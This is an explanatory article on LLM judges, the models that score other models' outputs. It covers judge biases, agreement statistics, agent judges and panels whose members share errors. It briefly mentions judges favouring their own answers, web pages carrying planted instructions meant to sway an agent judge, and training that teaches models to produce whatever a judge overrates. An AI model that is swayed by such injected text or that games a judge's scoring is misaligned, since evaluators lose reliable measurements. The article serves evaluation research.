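# Future directions for LLM judges: panels, calibrated uncertainty, human-AI evaluation and consistency guarantees

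## What an LLM judge does and how it goes wrong

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that scores or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human rater. Developers use LLM judges because most of what a chatbot writes has no single correct answer to check it against. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but it cannot detect whether a summary leaves out the main point. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words that an output shares with a reference text, so they undervalue good answers that are worded differently. People can judge these outputs, but they are too slow and expensive to rate every output of a model in training. LLM judges are faster, but they also make mistakes. Researchers have proposed four remedies: combining several judges,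 attaching a probability to each verdict, dividing the work between judges and people, and proving that a judge's verdicts do not contradict each other.

### Inputs and outputs

A judge is often an ordinary chat model given a prompt that contains instructions, criteria, the user's question and one or more answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic arrangements. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score, from 1 to 10 in their version. Either prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics. Their pairwise prompt instructs the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to write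 a short explanation before its verdict.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" gives an example that starts with a question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. A follow-up asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, repeated a phrase about the money supply three times. Vicuna-13B, a version of LLaMA-13B trained on conversations, wrote a few sentences each on interest rates, inflation and employment. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, called the first answer repetitive and chose the second, a verdict few people would dispute. But GPT-4 also called the second answer accurate, although that answer says bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down.

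When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and 100 models make 4,950. Scoring each answer separately avoids this growth, but single scores can miss small differences between two good answers, and they tend to shift when the developer replaces the judge model.

To measure how well such verdicts match people's, Zheng and colleagues also collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 two-part questions. On the first part of each question, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the source of the often-repeated claim that judges agree with people over 80% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from about 70%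 for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The judge and the models it compared date from early 2023, so these results are weak evidence about a 2026 judge choosing between two strong answers.

### What judges are used for in 2026

LLM judges are now used for much more than leaderboards. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that filter machine-written training data and judges that supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes others that screen outputs for harmful content, rank search results or pick the most promising line of reasoning while a model is still working on a problem. A judge's error on a leaderboard puts a model in the wrong place, but an error in training can teach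 the model to produce whatever the judge overrates.

Some judges also run tools and checks of their own. You et al. write the older kind as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ uses only an item $x$ and the supplied context $C$ to reach a verdict $\hat{y}$. This works poorly when the item is the record of an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. The record may include a claim that a file was repaired, for example, and an agent judge can open the file to check. It chooses an action, such as running code or searching the web, adds the result to its findings, and then either chooses another action or gives its verdict. Under You et al.'s definition, a judge qualifies only if at least one step obtains evidence, checks something specific or reconsiders a judgment in light of another check, so asking five models for the same overall score is not enough.

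The measured gains from this are uneven. You et al. compared five agent judges with three judges that reason at length but use no tools, all small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style, an agent judge called TIR-Judge scored 83.7% and the best tool-free judge scored 73.9%. The other four agent judges scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, below all three tool-free ones. On JudgeBench, which uses answer pairs with an objectively correct choice, the best tool-free judge scored 67.7%, slightly above TIR-Judge's 66.7%. Both tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they only partly measure the ability to find missing evidence, which is the main reason to build an agent judge. Tools can also introduce new errors, because a search can return weak evidence and a web page can contain planted instructions meant to sway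 the verdict.

### Four sources of error

A language model usually draws each next word from a probability distribution, so two identical calls can give different results. A judge might give a summary 7 out of 10, then 8 when someone runs the same prompt again. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, count this random variation among the main threats to reliability. It is the easiest error to deal with, because the average of many calls is stable, though that average may still be wrong.

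Judge bias is a systematic difference between the judge's verdicts and people's, so averaging more verdicts does not remove it. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, which made the answers longer without adding anything new. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. The order of the answers can also bias a judge. Given two answers about business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 preferred whichever came first, and its explanation each time was that this answer was more detailed. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, list fourteen biases, including a preference for cheerful answers and for answers that cite an authority. Some biases are hard to establish. Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher than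 people did, but Zheng and colleagues thought their data too limited to show that judges favour their own answers.

A judge can also go wrong because it doesn't know enough about the subject. Li, Dong and colleagues imagine a judge comparing two answers about COVID-19, one based on current World Health Organization guidelines and the other on the 2020 guidelines. A judge that has never seen the newer guidelines may pick the outdated answer. Running it again or giving it a stricter prompt will not help, because neither supplies the missing information.

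An LLM judge's errors can come from bias even when they look like ignorance. In another of the 2023 examples, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. GPT-4 was shown two answers, $115 and $295. It judged $295 correct and wrote out a sum to match, 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. When asked the question on its own, it answered $280, so it could do the arithmetic but was misled by the wrong answer it was shown. On ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and to 3 when the prompt included its own solution, produced separately beforehand.

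The last source of error is disagreement among people. Suppose that six readers in ten prefer a short answer and four prefer a long one. A judge that always picks the short answer matches a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time, and no judge can do better. Two randomly chosen readers agree with each other 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by following the majority, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. This may be how GPT-4 did so.

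### Terms for measuring a judge

A reference label is the verdict that a judge's verdict is compared against, usually one person's verdict or the majority verdict of several people. It can itself be wrong. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the reference label.

For pass-or-fail verdicts it helps to split this figure in two. Sensitivity is the share of items with a "pass" reference label that the judge also passes. Specificity is the share of items with a "fail" reference label that the judge also fails. Take 100 answers, of which people accept 80 and reject 20. A judge that passes 76 of the 80 and fails 10 of the 20 has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 50% and an agreement rate of 86%. A judge that passes everything still reaches 80% agreement, with a specificity of zero, which is one reason why high agreement can mislead. Cohen's kappa, a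 statistic that Li, Dong and colleagues recommend for categorical labels, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The first judge gets a kappa of about 0.51 and the second gets 0.

Sensitivity and specificity are familiar from medical screening, and some of the statistical methods also come from there. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a 1978 paper by the epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from screening test results.

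Estimating a judge's error rates requires a calibration set, which is a sample of items that people have labelled. Researchers also use calibration sets to choose thresholds, such as the confidence below which they will not accept a verdict. These estimates and thresholds apply to new items only under some assumption about how the new items relate to the calibration items. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration items with new ones would not change their joint probability distribution. If a company draws 500 conversations at random from last month's traffic for labelling, the rest of that month's conversations are exchangeable with them. The assumption fails if staff pick out the hard conversations to label, or if the company then launches a new chatbot that writes in another style. It can also fail when the judge changes. Gu and colleagues warn of "evaluation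 drift", in which the June version of a judge marks down a response that the March version accepted.

### Four proposals

All four remedies appear in the surveys' lists of future work. Li, Dong and colleagues call for "collective judgment", in which several models pool their verdicts. Such a panel should reduce random variation, and it can offset a bias or a gap in knowledge that only some of its members have. It will keep any bias that all its members share, such as favoring long answers.

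Gu and colleagues want better ways of quantifying a judge's uncertainty. They want judges to be calibrated, so that 80% of the verdicts given with 80% confidence agree with the reference label. Confidence scores show which verdicts to doubt, but don't correct them. They are mainly relevant to ignorance (epistemic uncertainty), which more labels can reduce, and disagreement among people (aleatoric uncertainty), which more labels cannot reduce. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) connects this proposal with agent judges by having its judge search for evidence only when its uncertainty crosses a calibrated threshold.

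Dividing work between LLM judges and people mainly helps to correct the judge's bias and fill gaps in its knowledge. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the judge select a small set of items, such as the difficult ones, for human annotators, and note that few studies had examined this kind of cooperation. You and colleagues propose that a judge with weak evidence escalate the item to further tools, other agents or a person. People can supply knowledge the judge lacks, and a sample they label shows the direction and size of the judge's bias. Expert time is scarce, though, and *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) addresses where to use it.

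The fourth proposal, consistency guarantees, is the most theoretical. Gu and colleagues argue that work on the reliability of judges relies on benchmarks and lacks a theory, and they ask for formal definitions of consistency and robustness. Li, Dong and colleagues point out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. Judges are also not always transitive, meaning that a judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C. A guarantee of consistency would limit random variation and any bias that makes a judge contradict itself, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. It would not correct a judge's ignorance or a bias such as always preferring the longer answer, because a judge with that bias is still transitive.

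## How many independent opinions a panel of judges holds

The oldest argument for asking several judges is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, and the members err independently. If $p$ is above one half, adding two members to an odd-sized group always makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. Extra members make the majority less likely to be right if $p$ is below one half.

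If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.384$. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. This rises to 94.2% with five such judges and 98.0% with nine.

These calculations multiply the judges' probabilities together, which is only correct if one judge's mistake on an item makes another judge's mistake on it neither more nor less likely. Three identical judges that are each right 80% of the time and always vote alike have a majority that is also right 80% of the time. Overlapping errors can even make a majority less accurate than its members. Three judges who each get 20 of 100 items wrong make 60 mistakes in total. If exactly two judges are wrong on each of 30 items, the majority is wrong on all 30 and right on only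 70.

### An early case for panels

In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues made an early and much-cited case for panels of LLM judges. They combined three small models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared this panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge, and with each of the panel's members. In three tests, the judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and human annotators judged the same answers. The fourth test compared the judges' rankings of chatbots with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

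| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Chatbot Arena (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The rank correlation here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The panel beat GPT-4 on every test and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Its lead over its best member was much smaller, and on HotpotQA it did worse than Haiku.

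GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of its prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that it was using outside knowledge when it only had to match an answer to a reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, level with GPT-3.5. So the study is good evidence that a cheap panel can replace an expensive judge, but weaker evidence that a panel beats its best member.

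The panel also had an advantage in how evenly it scored different models. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy scores that judges and people gave various models on two sets of questions that each took several searches to answer. Overall, the gaps between the judges' scores and people's had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least even judge. A panel can cancel out biases that point in different directions, such as each judge's generosity towards its own answers.

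### Counting effective votes

Condorcet's theorem does not cover judges who tend to make the same errors, but a formula from survey research helps to describe them. In 1965, the survey statistician Leslie Kish described how much information a sample loses when its members resemble each other, as neighbours do. Ten interviews on one street provide less information about a city than ten spread across it.

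For a panel of $k$ judges, let $e_j$ be 1 when judge $j$ disagrees with the reference label and 0 when it agrees. Suppose that each $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and that the mean correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\bar\rho\,\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

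The first term in the middle expression comes from the judges' own variances, and the second from the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of judges. If the judges were independent, $n$ of them would have an average error with variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $n$ gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho}$$

As the correlation between $k$ judges rises from zero to one, their effective number of votes falls from $k$ to one. Nine judges with a mean correlation of $\bar\rho = 0.391$ give $9 / (1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation raises this number towards a limit of $1/\bar\rho$, here about 2.6. At this correlation, two judges who are each wrong on 30% of items are both wrong on about 17% of items, compared with 9% if they were independent.

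But the number of effective votes does not determine how often the majority is right. In the example with 30 paired mistakes, the correlation between any two judges is 0.375, the panel has 1.7 effective votes, and its majority is right on 70 items. Suppose instead that all three judges fail together on 10 items and that each fails alone on 10 others. Each judge is still wrong on 20 items and the correlation is still 0.375, so the panel still has 1.7 effective votes, but its majority is right on 90 items, slightly more than for three independent judges. To find out how correlation affects the panel's accuracy, researchers have to examine the majority verdicts.

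### Nine judges on language inference

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured both the correlation between judges and how much it weakens a panel. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. People often disagree about the answer, for example about whether "a man is playing a guitar on a stage" entails "a man is performing for an audience". The ChaosNLI dataset (Nie et al., 2020) has labels from 100 people for every item, so it shows how divided they are. Two of its three parts, MNLI and SNLI, use the three labels above. In the third, AlphaNLI, the task is to choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation.

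Kohli drew 1,000 items from each part, with equal shares of low, medium and high human disagreement, and used the majority of each item's 100 labels as its reference label. The nine judges came from seven model families and dated from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. On MNLI, their individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%.

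Kohli simulated a panel to estimate how well independent judges would do. For each judge, Kohli counted how often it gave each label to items with each reference label, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. For each item, the simulation drew every judge's verdict at random from those rates, independently of the other judges, and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times. The simulated judges had the same strengths and weaknesses as the real ones, but they shared no mistakes beyond those due to an item's general difficulty.

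| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of simulated independent panel | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy of actual panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The actual panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0 points on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI. Kohli measured difficulty by three levels of human disagreement, which may be crude, but using ten levels still left 66% to 87% of the shortfall unexplained.

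The best single judge roughly tied with the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other two sets. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. Verga and colleagues compared their 2024 panel with every member, although Kohli reconciles the two results by describing the earlier study as a comparison with the average member. The results more likely differ because a panel helps most when its members are about equally good. On Natural Questions, where the 2024 panel won, its members' kappas were within 0.023 of each other. When one judge is much better than the rest, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on SNLI, weaker judges can outvote it. But a developer needs human labels to identify the best judge, and the one that scores highest of nine on a single set of items will tend to look slightly better than it is.

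Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it appears. They were unanimous on 319 MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Unanimity still helped identify safer verdicts, since the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the remaining items. All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent.

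Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Of the 51 items, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the correlation. When Kohli kept only the 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had 2.67 effective votes.

Nine effective votes would be an unrealistic target even for people. Kohli sampled ten human labels per item at random and got between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Random sampling makes the labels on any given item independent, but the formula still gives a correlation because some items divide people more than others, and all ten labels are more likely to be wrong on those items. The LLM panel loses roughly half of the attainable information when compared with this human figure, rather than three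 quarters when compared with nine votes.

Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and added randomness to the judges' outputs, but the number of effective votes on MNLI stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Adding more judges does not help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on ChaosNLI and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

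Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. One method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement between judges, without any human labels. Another gives more weight to judges that did better on a labelled sample. The best result from either was on AlphaNLI, where the Dawid–Skene method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap to the simulated panel. On MNLI the same method lowered accuracy to 70.7%. This can happen when judges make the same errors, because the method treats their agreement as a sign of reliability.

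Kohli reports that weighting closes at most 11% of the gap, but this headline figure excludes a less stable method that gives less weight to judges with correlated errors. That method closed 20.6% of the gap on a fourth dataset but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote from such a panel, but tests of three methods are not enough to support that conclusion.

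### Why models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models to see whether models, including those from competing companies, make different mistakes. Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Random choice is a low baseline, because both people and models are more likely to choose some wrong options than others.

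Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models most often gave the same answer when both were wrong. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more on the questions they both got wrong, even after allowing for those factors. In the HELM data, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement. These are only associations, and they leave much of the agreement unexplained. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

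In Kohli's panel, too, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest error correlation, at 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, effective votes fell to 1.93. The best judges' remaining errors cluster on the same hard items, which offsets any benefit from mixing companies.

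Researchers have several explanations for shared errors but little evidence to decide between them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models on difficult science questions, though the sample was too small for firm conclusions. It suggests biases from similar training text, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes. If a question's answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, which can make good models look worse than they are. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a cheaper kind of automatic judge, and suggests that judges may also share errors because they read too literally or avoid giving top grades.

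Errors that a judge shares with the model it is marking distort an evaluation even when there is only one judge. Kim and colleagues had a model mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. Whenever both made the same mistake, the judge marked a wrong answer as right. Judges therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they could not give credit for correct answers to questions they had got wrong. Adding judges corrects this only to the extent that the new judges make different mistakes.

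### From inference labels to open-ended answers

Choosing one of three labels for a pair of sentences differs from comparing two essays, so Kohli also ran the same nine judges on 1,000 items from RewardBench, a dataset of paired answers in which one answer is known to be better. The judges had 1.99 effective votes, slightly fewer than on MNLI. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the simulated independent panel and 95.5% for the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that the correlation also occurs outside language inference. But RewardBench has fixed correct choices, and Kohli notes that correlations could differ for open-ended answers.

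*SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations, combining various models and prompts, that checked machine-written labels for products in online shops. The panel outperformed every individual judge, even though the judges' mean error correlation of 0.36 gave it only about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 between configurations from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families, so here a new family added more independence than a new prompt did.

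*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) is the closest test of open-ended judging with recent models. Han and Kim gave 4,000 comparisons that Chatbot Arena users had voted on in 2025 to five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a judge that changed its choice with the order counted as undecided on that pair. The majority of the five had a kappa of 0.267 with the users' votes, below Flash-Lite's 0.302. The panel's ranking of the nine chatbots was also further from the users' ranking than the rankings of the two best judges were. Here too, weaker judges may have made the panel worse. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of only 0.052, perhaps because it ran with its reasoning switched off.

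Han and Kim also checked how often three judges from different companies, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, all disagreed with the user. This happened on 15.8% of the 2,351 comparisons where none of the judges was undecided, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. This looks like Kohli's result, but each comparison had only one human vote, and Han and Kim warn that unusual votes could produce the same pattern.

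Suppose that one user in four votes for the answer most readers would reject, and that three judges, erring independently, each agree with most readers 85% of the time. All three judges would then disagree with the user on 15.6% of comparisons, whereas multiplying their individual disagreement rates would predict 3.4%. Judges whose errors are independent could therefore have produced almost exactly the figures that Han and Kim observed.

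The judges' totals for each developer are better evidence of shared bias, because unusual votes largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. All five judges rated models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than users did, by 3 to 19 percentage points when a tie counts as half a win. These gaps measure distance from users' preferences, and users may be swayed by style or miss factual errors. The judges' other biases differed. For example, Opus favoured Anthropic's models, while Haiku marked them down.

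Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, published a similar comparison, *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, in September 2026. It reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim's account of the study, twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026, and when all twelve chose the same answer, the user agreed only 60.6% of the time. A unanimous panel is therefore a poor predictor of what one user will prefer, although some of the disagreement comes from unusual votes rather than errors by the judges.

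Relying on a unanimous verdict is even riskier when the judges check facts without sources. *JuryProbe* (2026) addresses panels whose members miss the same false claims, and proposes checking their riskiest "accept" verdicts against evidence.

Scientific peer review tests panels on much longer texts. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports on a December 2026 study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. The combined panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. This figure is not directly comparable with Kohli's effective votes, which count independent LLM judges, because it counts human reviewers, who make plenty of errors themselves. But the eight reviews together missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers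 had identified, so there were weaknesses that all eight models missed. Letting the models read each other's reviews brought their ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

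## Choosing and weighting the members of a panel

A panel can consist of repeated calls to one judge or single calls to different judges. Repeated calls reduce only random variation, whereas different judges can also offset biases they do not share. Suppose a single judge scores an answer half a point too high on average, with a standard deviation of one point. The mean of 16 calls has a standard deviation of only a quarter of a point, but it is still half a point too high on average.

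### Repeated calls to one judge

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how repeated calls affect a judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2. Each item has one correct answer and three worse ones, and the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10. A judgment counted as right only if the correct answer had the highest mean score, with no tie. They also tried adding one sentence to the prompt for each type of question. For mathematics, for example, they told the judge to focus on whether the steps and the final answer were correct. They switched off step-by-step reasoning in all the models.

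| Judge | Calls per answer | Added sentence | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | no | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | yes | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | no | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | yes | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | yes | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | yes | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The headline gain of 13.5 points is the difference between Haiku's 85.8% and the 72.3% that a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored with a single call. Compared with itself, GPT-5.4 gained 11.9 points. Smaller models gained more from repetition. Eight calls added 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. Three calls produced about 70% of the gain.

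Much of this improvement may come from breaking ties. Ties counted as wrong, and they fell from 20.4% of items with one GPT-5.4 call per answer to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had been between the correct answer and one other, tossing a coin would have raised accuracy to about 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a difference of only 2 points. That is an extreme case, but a developer who can accept coin tosses does have less to gain from repeated calls. Lail and Markham note that reasoning reduces random variation, so repeated calls might help less when reasoning is switched on.

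Escalating to a larger model worked less well. Lail and Markham used the variation in GPT-5.4 mini's scores to decide how many calls to make to GPT-5.4. This reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, whereas eight calls to the small model alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times the baseline cost. Variation was a weak sign of error. When an item the small model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the wrong one had more variable scores only about 60% of the time. A biased judge can give the same wrong score on every call, so its errors may show no variation.

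### What 32 judges are worth in human labels

Li and colleagues' panel of 32 judges, mostly 2026 models including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3, had about two effective votes. That count depends only on whether each judge matched the majority label. Li and colleagues also compared the panel with groups of people, asking how many people's labels would reproduce the full spread of human opinion as closely as the panel did, and how many would have errors as diverse as the panel's.

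Suppose 60% of people label an item "entailment", 30% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction", while all 32 judges answer "entailment". The squared differences between the panel's shares and people's shares add up to $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.26$. The labels of $m$ randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error of $(1 - 0.6^2 - 0.3^2 - 0.1^2)/m = 0.54/m$. The panel therefore estimates the spread of opinion on this item about as well as $0.54/0.26$, or about 2.1, people would. Li and colleagues averaged the numerator and the denominator over all items before dividing.

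To measure the panel's diversity, they subtracted the human shares from each judge's vote and compared how similar these errors were across judges. They then found how many simulated people would have errors as varied as the panel's.

| Worth of 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| People, for matching the spread of opinion | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
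| People, for diversity of errors | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The last column comes from a different panel of 32 judges, which decided whether online comments were toxic. On the three inference datasets, Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 similar judges would make it worth at most 0.12 more people for matching the spread of opinion.

Diversity of errors gives the more flattering figure, but more diverse errors do not always mean a smaller error. Let the similarity between two judges' errors be 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For $k$ judges with equally large errors,

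$$\text{panel error} = \omega\,\frac{1+(k-1)\bar c}{k}, \qquad \text{diversity} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)(\bar c^{2}+v)}$$

where $\omega$ is the mean squared error of one judge, and $\bar c$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the similarities. The panel's error depends on the average similarity, whereas diversity depends on the average squared similarity, $\bar c^2 + v$. Squaring gives a pair of near-identical judges extra weight. It also removes the sign, so opposite errors, which cancel out, reduce diversity as much as identical ones.

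Li and colleagues constructed an example with four judges and items that divide people evenly, so that $\omega = 0.5$. In one panel, the judges form two unrelated pairs of identical judges. Two of the six pairwise similarities are 1 and four are 0, which gives a diversity of 2 and an error of 0.25. In another panel, all six similarities are 0.5. Its diversity is higher, at 2.29, but so is its error, at 0.31.

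The size of each judge's errors matters too. Among MNLI panels of the same size, the more diverse ones almost always matched human opinion better, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. On AlphaNLI the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42. Some panels there were diverse because they contained judges that were further from human opinion. When Li and colleagues divided each panel's error by the average error of its members, the correlations rose to at least 0.94.

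### Choosing the members

Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 judges, about 3.6 million panels on each of the four datasets. For both panel sizes on every dataset, at least one panel was more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the most accurate individual judges.

In one study, researchers found more diverse and more accurate panels without an exhaustive search. They started with the most accurate judges, tried every replacement of one or two members, and kept the most diverse panel that was also more accurate than the original. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and diversity by 25% to 56%. On SNLI, the best swap replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, ranked first and fourth for accuracy, with Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked 30th, and DeepSeek-V3.2, ranked last. This raised the five-judge panel's accuracy from 86.9% to 87.1%. Strong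 judges that make the same mistakes are partly redundant, so a weaker judge that makes different mistakes can be more useful. When the researchers chose panels for the highest accuracy rather than diversity, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

These gains are probably overestimated, because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same 1,000 items. If two panels differ in correctness on 50 of those items, the gap between their accuracies varies by about 0.7 points by chance, and picking the best of several thousand candidates favors panels that benefited from that chance. In a repeat with six of the 32 judges replaced, the five most accurate judges on MNLI formed the most accurate of all 201,376 five-judge panels.

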